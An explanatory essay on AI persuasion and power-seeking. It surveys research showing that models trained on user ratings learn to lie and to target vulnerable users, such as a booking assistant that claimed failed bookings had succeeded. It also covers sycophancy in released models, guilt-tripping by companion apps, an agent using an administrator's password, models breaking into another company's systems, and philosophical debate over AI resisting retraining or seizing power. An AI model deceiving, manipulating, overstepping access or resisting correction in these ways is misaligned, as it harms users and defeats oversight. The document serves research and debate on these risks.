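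Two leading developers reached different conclusions about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company measures before releasing a model and what safeguards each level of capability requires. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories the framework tracks. It said it would address the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

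That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI's approach makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses a model and how many people they reach, since a capability test measures neither. But usage rules bind only OpenAI's customers, and enforcing them depends on investigators noticing violations. Google DeepMind's capability threshold can prompt safeguards before release, but the company has to decide how large an effect in an experiment would signal severe harm outside it. That is difficult to decide because, in Kalla's results, the size of the effect depended heavily on the method.

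## How training for approval or engagement can reward manipulation

In most of the experiments described so far, someone had told the AI to persuade. A chatbot could also come to manipulate people when nobody wants it to, if its developer trains it on how users rate its replies or how long they keep talking. This could happen in four steps:

1. The developer collects a score for each reply, such as a thumbs-up, or a record of whether the user came back the next day.
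2. The model's replies vary, and a few happen to be manipulative. One might flatter a user, and another might play on guilt.
3. Some of those replies score better than an honest reply would have.
4. Training makes high-scoring replies more frequent, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to intend the result, just as nobody intended to lie when the broker's software kept a false deadline because it sold more.

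### Why training can favour manipulating a few people

Suppose people tell a chatbot they are excited about a risky fund, ask what it thinks, and score each reply from 0 to 1. An honest reply explains the risk, while a manipulative one says they have a rare gift for investing and that friends who urge caution are jealous. In this invented example, most users find the manipulative reply off-putting, but 2% love it.

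| | Honest reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of users | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The other 2% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The average score depends on who gets which reply:

- Honest with everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.796
- Manipulative with everyone: 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.314
- Manipulative only with the 2%: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.804

Training for the highest average score therefore favours being honest with almost everyone and manipulating the 2% of users who reward it. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would find about 49 honest replies for every manipulative one. Manipulating the 2% raises the average by only 0.008 over complete honesty, but training adjusts the model using individual replies, and a manipulative reply to one of these users scores 0.4 higher than an honest one.

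The example assumes that the model produces manipulative replies often enough for training to reinforce them, that only the user's score counts, and that users don't lower their scores when the fund loses money. It also assumes that the model can identify the 2% from the conversation. Manipulating one of them raises the score by 0.4, but manipulating anyone else lowers it by 0.5, so targeting raises the average score only if more than five in nine of the people the model manipulates belong to the 2%.

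Among 10,000 users, 200 belong to that group. Suppose the model recognises 180 of them. Targeting still raises the average score if the model also wrongly picks out 1% of the other 9,800 users (98 people), but lowers it if the model wrongly picks out 2% (196 people).

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this mechanism on small models. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.

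In another setting, users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers set up only 2% of them to reward the model for encouraging them to go ahead. After training, the model encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The 2% were easier to recognise because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that targeting also emerged without that hint.

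They then tried to prevent it. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But the booking assistant learned to talk people out of travelling instead of lying that bookings had succeeded. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

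The invented example shows why a filter can have this effect. If a check gives half of the manipulative replies a score of zero, their average among the 2% falls from 1.0 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 that honest replies score. But a subtler manipulative reply that scores 0.9 and is caught one time in ten averages 0.81, so training would favour it.

Ordinary safety tests didn't detect the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model did no worse than the original on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). Those tests didn't include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

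Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights. But no real person rated any of the replies, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. Their results show that training can produce targeted manipulation when manipulative replies win approval. They did not measure how often real users reward manipulation, and most of the evidence on that is more recent.

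### Sycophancy in released models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

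This is the best-documented case of the mechanism in a widely used product. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Unlike in the invented example, the model flattered people in general rather than a small group, which made the problem easy for the public to notice.

Other models were sycophantic too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose top-voted comment said the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On a broader set of questions and statements, the models explicitly endorsed people's actions far more often than human advisers did. When Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the work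 in *Science*, they reported that the models' rate was 49% higher than the human one.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 scenarios with a simulated user. An AI judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies. Sycophantic feedback was one of the three most common, with an average score above 3. However, the researchers gave each model a hidden instruction about its main objective, and the judge also read the model's private reasoning. So the scores show that newer models can still be sycophantic under pressure, but not how often they flatter people in ordinary use.

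### What sycophantic replies do to people

Cheng and colleagues also studied the effect on users. In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified in half of the conditions, and as unreasonable and unjustified in the other half.

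| Compared with people whose model disagreed with them | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right (1–7 scale) | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things (1–7 scale) | −0.49 |
| Rating of the quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher |

So people preferred the model that left them less willing to reconcile. They didn't seem to see it as biased, since they described it as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical model that way.

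But the critical model may have made people doubt themselves without good reason, and some of the preference for the sycophantic model may be a dislike of criticism. The experiment can't separate these effects because no group talked to a balanced model. Nobody knew who had been at fault either, and some people may have deserved the reassurance.

A companion experiment avoids that last problem. Its 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had found the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either agreed with that verdict or reassured them. The reassuring reply raised their belief that they were in the right by 2.04 points and lowered their willingness to repair things by 1.45. Both effects were larger than in the live conversations, though it is easier to change someone's mind about an imagined dispute than about their own. Cheng and colleagues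 reported a third experiment in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and again concluded that a single conversation could make people less willing to take responsibility.

### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

A company that earns money from an app's subscriptions or advertisements may care more about how long people stay than about how they rate each reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, gave to goodbye messages. Roughly 40% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for going or hinting that they would miss something.

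The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with about 3,300 US adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Longer use is therefore an even worse guide to a user's interests than approval, because an angry user who stays to argue counts as a success by that measure.

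The study can't show whether these tactics came from training. A company could have written them into the app's instructions, or the model could have picked them up from romantic dialogue in its training data. One of the six apps, focused on wellbeing, showed no sign of them, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Measuring only the length of each conversation would not reveal this effect, but tracking users for several months might.

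### Disempowerment in 1.5 million real conversations

Experiments can't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. To estimate this, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the AI's, or leading them to act against their own values. AI classifiers rated the conversations so that no person had to read them.

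The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that family members and government agents were conspiring against them. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate and severe risks together were much more common in some areas than in others:

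| Subject of the conversation | Share with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

These figures measure risk rather than harm. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them and that they regretted sending it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

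When Claude distorted someone's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by inventing information outright. Users usually asked for confirmation, received it, and built on it in their next message. Much of this is closer to excessive agreement than to an adviser inventing a deadline. Claude may often not have been trying to steer the user at all, but the agreement can still leave them worse off.

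Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment than to the average conversation. The same was true of conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Users were less likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations in which they had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

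This is evidence for the third step of the mechanism, that some harmful replies score well. It is only a correlation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who already like Claude may be more willing to confide in it and to give it a thumbs-up. But the pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect higher ratings for conversations about relationships.

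The share of rated conversations with these risks also rose during the period, especially from about June 2025. This may reflect changes in the models, in who left ratings, or in what people were willing to tell a chatbot, and the researchers couldn't determine which.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

People might also worry that chatbots push users towards particular choices in everyday conversations. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions based on Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. The researchers told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it no such instruction in others.

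Without the instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. These figures are less alarming than they sound because the researchers' list of 40 techniques includes a lot of ordinary good advice. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. Giving someone reasons is rational persuasion, and it is hard to give useful advice without it. Model replies also tend to be long, which gives them more room for at least one technique.

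The humans, by contrast, sometimes used threats and time pressure. The models never made threats, and time pressure was rare or absent in their replies. On this evidence, an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to invent a midnight deadline for the saver unless someone gives it a reason to.

Two findings are less reassuring. Framing, which means presenting information in a way that favours one view, appeared in 34.3% of replies, and whether it is manipulative depends on what the reply leaves out. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies offered encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement is often kind and helpful, but it can lead someone to persist with a harmful plan. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques in simulated conversations and didn't measure whether the techniques changed real people's minds.

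### Whether developers can measure and correct the problem

One response is that sycophancy is an ordinary product fault, which developers can find, measure and fix. OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Tests by Yue and colleagues also give this view some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models averaged more than 30 out of 150 for manipulation, while GPT-5.4 scored lower even though it was about as generally capable. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter, and greater capability needn't bring more manipulation.

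Many developers combine approval with other standards rather than using raw approval as the reward. They train a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would choose. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. Users' ratings had suggested a preference for disempowering replies. The preference model showed no such preference, but using it didn't make those replies less common either.

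Training on preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in stages and had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. The first stage, on conspiracy texts, stopped the model refusing requests to persuade. Further training on persuasive arguments raised the average change in readers' attitudes from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. In the last stage, the model learned to favour the more persuasive of two arguments. This raised the average only to 0.185, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

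This is weak evidence against the feedback mechanism, because the researchers rewarded attitude change rather than approval. The last stage also reused data from the stage before, which left less for the model to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues found roughly the opposite in their 2025 experiments, where a reward model helped more than imitation did. Which stage of training matters therefore probably depends on the model and the data.

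The main weakness of the product-fault view is that companies usually learn about faults, such as an app crashing, from users' complaints. But when a chatbot tells people that they were right and their partner was wrong, they rate it highly and plan to come back. OpenAI's trial users liked the update that the company later had to withdraw. A company also has less reason to fix a fault that keeps customers than one that drives them away.

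The view is therefore fairly convincing for flattery aimed at everyone, which developers can test for and outsiders can notice, but much less so for manipulation of a small group, which may not show up in average ratings or standard tests. Nobody has yet shown that a released model learned from real users' ratings to target such a group, but few researchers outside the companies have the data to check.

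Asking users for their ratings later could help. In the invented example, if half of the 2% withdrew their approval after losing money in the fund, the manipulative reply would average 0.5 and the honest reply would score higher. The lower ratings from people who had acted against their own values suggest that regret can correct ratings in this way. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, and most of them expressed no regret. To catch those cases, a developer would have to check whether the replies were true, regardless of their ratings.

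## The argument that AI agents would seek power as a means

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people if its training rewards manipulation, but an agent might seek power even if its training never rewarded power-seeking, because power helps with almost any task. This tendency is called instrumental convergence, and the sales-report agent that logged in with an administrator's password is a small example of it.

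### Five premises

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI would want to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, almost regardless of what its goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 article and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he suggested that the default result of creating a superintelligent machine could be an existential catastrophe. As Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), neither Omohundro nor Bostrom's 2012 article said much about power as such. Later writers gave it a central place, among them Joe Carlsmith in a 2021 report. In outline, the argument has five premises:

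1. People will build capable agents that pursue goals over long spans of time.
2. Power, such as money, computing resources, access or freedom from being switched off, helps with most goals.
3. The agents will see this and act on it.
4. Their goals will differ from ours enough that their gaining power would be bad for us.
5. They could succeed.

If all five premises are true, people could permanently lose control of their future. The argument can be worrying even if each premise is uncertain. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is about a 33% chance that all five are true.

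The second premise is meant to hold even if we can't predict an agent's final goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on superintelligence, compares such agents to drivers, who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. The fourth premise relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

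### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to formalize the argument mathematically. They model an agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

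They define the power of a state as the value an agent can attain from it, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent waits. E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction at the front turns the total into a weighted average of reward per step.

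For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 0.6. The discounted total is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Subtracting the initial 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again.

Suppose the agent has two moves. The first takes it to outcome A, where it stays. The second takes it to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. It cares only about where it ends up. We don't know how much it values each outcome, so we draw the four values independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best. The best policy takes the first move only if A has the highest value, which happens one time in four, and takes the second move the other three times.

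If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The probability of taking the second move is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence. If the values ran from 0 to 10, the powers would be 5 and 7.5, but the probability would still be 3/4.

The theorem doesn't require random draws. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value falls on B, C or D. Turner and colleagues prove something similar for a large class of environments. If one action leads to a set of possibilities that contains a relabelled copy of what another action leads to, the larger set is better under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the smaller set is.

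This matters for safety because such models often represent shutdown as a state that, like A, leads nowhere else. If an agent could reach 99 other lasting outcomes by staying on, and we drew the values as before, shutdown would be best only one time in a hundred. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, only the final screen is left if a ghost catches the player, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. This part of the result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

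### From the theorem to human disempowerment

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They didn't prove this, and there are three main gaps between what they did prove and a loss of human control.

One limitation is that the result depends on the choice of distribution. If we count every reassignment of rewards equally, we learn what an agent would do if nobody had influenced its goals. But developers train agents for particular purposes. If A is "stop when asked" and training makes it the agent's most valued outcome 95% of the time, the agent takes the second move only 5% of the time, even though that is still the better move under 18 of the 24 assignments.

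The philosopher David Thorstad argues this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more swaps that favour crime, but hardly changes how likely he is to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

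Thorstad also offers a counterexample called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent would enter it under most reward functions. We could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

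In the small case, if B, C and D are so alike that the agent always gives them the same value, the second move is best only half the time. The best defence of the argument is probably that the ways of staying switched on do differ, since an agent that keeps running can write reports, calculate digits of pi or cure a disease. That restores some of the argument's force, but we would have to examine which outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about instead of just counting them.

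Trained agents also differ greatly from optimal ones. Turner and colleagues note that trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. They expect their main conclusions to carry over because researchers keep trying to bring trained policies closer to the optimum. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad objects that such models make the agent a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so. He also points out that a trained system may not pursue the reward used to train it. A system rewarded for finishing tasks may have learned to ask permission along the way, and it may keep asking when permission no longer helps.

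Finally, an agent can keep its options open, for example by staying switched on, without taking control of anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that the group would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so the argument also needs its fourth premise.

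### Why useful things may not be worth pursuing

The third premise moves from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that Bostrom makes this move too quickly. Having a billion dollars might help Gallow with many projects, but it doesn't follow that trying to become a billionaire would be rational, because the attempt would take time and probably fail.

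Adding a penalty to the second move in the small case shows how much this matters. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the second move is best changes as follows.

| Cost of the second move | How often it is still best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

A cost equal to a quarter of the whole range of values therefore removes the bias towards keeping options open.

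In response to the claim that a superintelligent agent could acquire power with little downside, Gallow argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling it small assumes something about the agent's desires. This argument works better for lost time than for risk. How much an agent minds spending an hour away from its task depends on its desires, but its chance of failing or getting caught depends largely on its skill.

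Gallow then considers what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, named Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. The calculation assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out, independently of the others and with no world favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

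When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, those that leave less to chance are more likely to be chosen. An act sure to produce one world is worth exactly as much to Sia as that world, which may be a great deal. An act that could produce any of fifty worlds is worth the average of their values, weighted by their chances, so its value is less likely to be very high. In one of Gallow's examples, the most predictable of three acts has a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable has a 29% chance.

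Gallow finds two more biases when choices come in sequence. Sia is more likely to preserve its desires and to choose acts that allow more choices later, as in the small case. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources. For instance, improving its own mind could leave more to chance, because Sia can't be sure what it would choose afterwards. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the likely result.

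Discussing a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow told a reader that two biases work in opposite directions when a plan involves gaining power. More plans begin with gaining power, because it allows more choices later, but those plans also tend to be less predictable. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

This analysis faces two good objections. The first is that the results about one-off choices have little to do with instrumental convergence, which is about getting into a better position for later. The second is that it is odd to treat the value of each world as independent, since an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Gallow has a fair answer to the first, since the results about sequential choices cover preparation for later ones and still fall well short of supporting Bostrom's list.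 Gallow could answer the second by saying that deciding which worlds are similar enough to deserve similar values already assumes something about what Sia wants. But that answer also makes the results less informative about real agents, whose goals will have some structure.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that slightly raises the chance of success counts, then having a second copy of the office key promotes the goal of finishing the sales report. The second premise is then easy to satisfy, but the agent has very little reason to go to any trouble to get the key.

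### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks the second premise contains an important truth and tries to state it without assuming rewards over time or a particular environment. He measures an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its goals come from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out only indifference to everything.

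He then compares two positions, using four ways in which the first can be more powerful than the second.

| The more powerful position | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Offers every lottery the other does, and more | More likely than not to choose it |
| Offers those lotteries with room to improve on them in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| Offers every lottery the other does, and more, once we swap the names of some outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
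| Offers them with room to improve in every direction, once we swap some names | More likely than not to choose it |

An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened without it. Survival therefore adds to the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) the agent can choose from, without removing any. Free information does the same, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

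Gallow objects to definitions that make it trivially true that power is useful. Free birthday candles are never a disadvantage either, but nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents would risk. If a position lets an agent improve on every lottery it could otherwise have, the agent will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it. Extra money or computing power might offer such an improvement, while birthday candles don't. Tarsney admits, though, that the claim that money and computing power help with every goal requires a good deal of idealisation.

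He also proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every case and predict what random agents do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two offers. The first lets it remove one outcome and get equal chances of the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others.

| Expected value of the offer | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
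|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants power to avoid a disaster, while one that is hard to please wants power to reach a rare prize. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which option gives it more power in any sense that predicts its choice. Most real choices are like this, because they open some possibilities and close others.

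The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The argument is therefore most predictive for an agent with a real chance of dominating everyone else. If future agents live in a world with many powerful rivals, where grabbing power is dangerous and rules out other good things, Tarsney thinks the argument may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

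An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, as many people do. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to have a liking for power. This is a good reply if we are that ignorant, but developers don't have to be. They can train an agent to ask before it takes new permissions, and test whether it does.

### Whether an agent would protect its goals

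In many versions of the argument, an agent would resist having its goals changed, since an agent with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. Such resistance would increase the danger described in the fourth premise, because developers might be unable to correct a mistake. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes the prediction that agents would resist.

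The paper's argument depends on a distinction between choosing suitable means to an end and choosing ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only the means. An agent is irrational in this sense if it has a goal and fails to take a means the goal requires. An agent that gives up a goal isn't irrational in this sense, because it no longer has that goal. For example, a man who stops wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational for skipping piano practice.

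The best reply is that the agent still has its old goal before the change. Suppose engineers plan to retrain the sales-report agent on Thursday to handle tax forms instead. If its goal on Wednesday is for the company to have good sales reports all year, blocking the retraining would serve that goal. Gallow's result also supports this reply, since even an agent with random desires is somewhat biased towards preserving them.

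However, the reply works only if the agent has a goal that extends beyond Thursday. An agent that only wants to finish this week's report by Wednesday night has no goal left to protect by then. The timing problem therefore shows that goal preservation doesn't follow from rationality alone. It is less reassuring about an agent that has long-term aims and knows when developers intend to retrain it.

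### Whether it would want familiar kinds of power

In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), Wang questions the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that an AI would recognise the same things as power that people do. AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are systems that could match people across most kinds of mental work. An agent decides what is useful based on its world model, its internal picture of how one thing leads to another. If that picture differs enough from ours, the agent may see no use for money or political office, and it is unclear whether it would seek any familiar kind of power.

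An AI agent's model of the world may differ from ours, which weakens arguments that assume the things useful for most goals are the things humans find useful. But an agent can succeed only if its model gets the facts relevant to its task right. An agent that works in a company has to predict correctly that a password opens a database and that a cloud provider will cut off its computing supply if it isn't paid. Today's language models also learn about the world largely from what people have written. Familiar forms of power are therefore a reasonable first guess at what such agents would find useful.

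Wang considers the argument only partly reassuring, because an AGI with an unfamiliar world model might find kinds of power that nobody has thought of, and people are bad at guarding against what they don't recognise. Wang therefore proposes that researchers try to align a system's world model, as well as its values, with ours.

### How much power, and at whose expense

An agent can want some power without wanting all of it. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

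- certain things, such as power, would help many agents to reach their goals;
- many agents would be likely to pursue those things;
- they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Only the last claim is strong enough to support the conclusion. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For the conclusion to follow, an agent would have to care so little about such things that it would accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goals.

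Defenders of the strong claim often say that developers will soon deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but people have no reason to fear it. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the amount it could achieve would outweigh everything people would lose.

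Thorstad thinks known failures of training don't show misalignment on that scale. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks systems trained on much of human knowledge are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, explaining that its purpose would be to save lives.

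That answer is evidence that the model understands the moral point, and it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be too stupid to see what its instructions meant. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do, because describing good behaviour is easier than sticking to it through a long task with a score at the end. OpenAI's models could presumably also have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, yet some of them broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident was far less serious than an attempt to disempower humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad's main point about degree.

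### The dispute over survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approached the question from the other end. In their paper *AI Survival Stories*, they begin with a simple argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their future. They then list four ways in which people might survive the next few thousand years:

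- scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us;
- people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that these arguments fail to cast much doubt on the third story. Even if AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, the conflict needn't end in destruction. Countries plan for the long term, put their own citizens first, and often come into conflict, but we don't conclude from this alone that they will wipe out humanity; we would want to know how that would happen.

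Svarc makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him. Proponents would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power gives an AI its best chance of getting what it wants overall, even if that destroys humanity. Svarc says Cappelen and his co-authors never defend this claim. More capable agents may also have more complicated goals, possibly including a wish to avoid violence or respect procedures.

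Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept much of this in their reply. They had never claimed that alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed, and they agree that the exact force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. But they think the comparison with countries is too comforting. Countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can hurt the other, and people may have no way to deter vastly more powerful systems. They add that over thousands of years even countries pose a serious risk of extinction.

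They also suggest that people could strengthen the motive by treating AI systems badly. If developers constantly destroyed such systems and replaced them with better ones, took the products of their labour and frustrated most of their goals, a system's desire to preserve itself or gain power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

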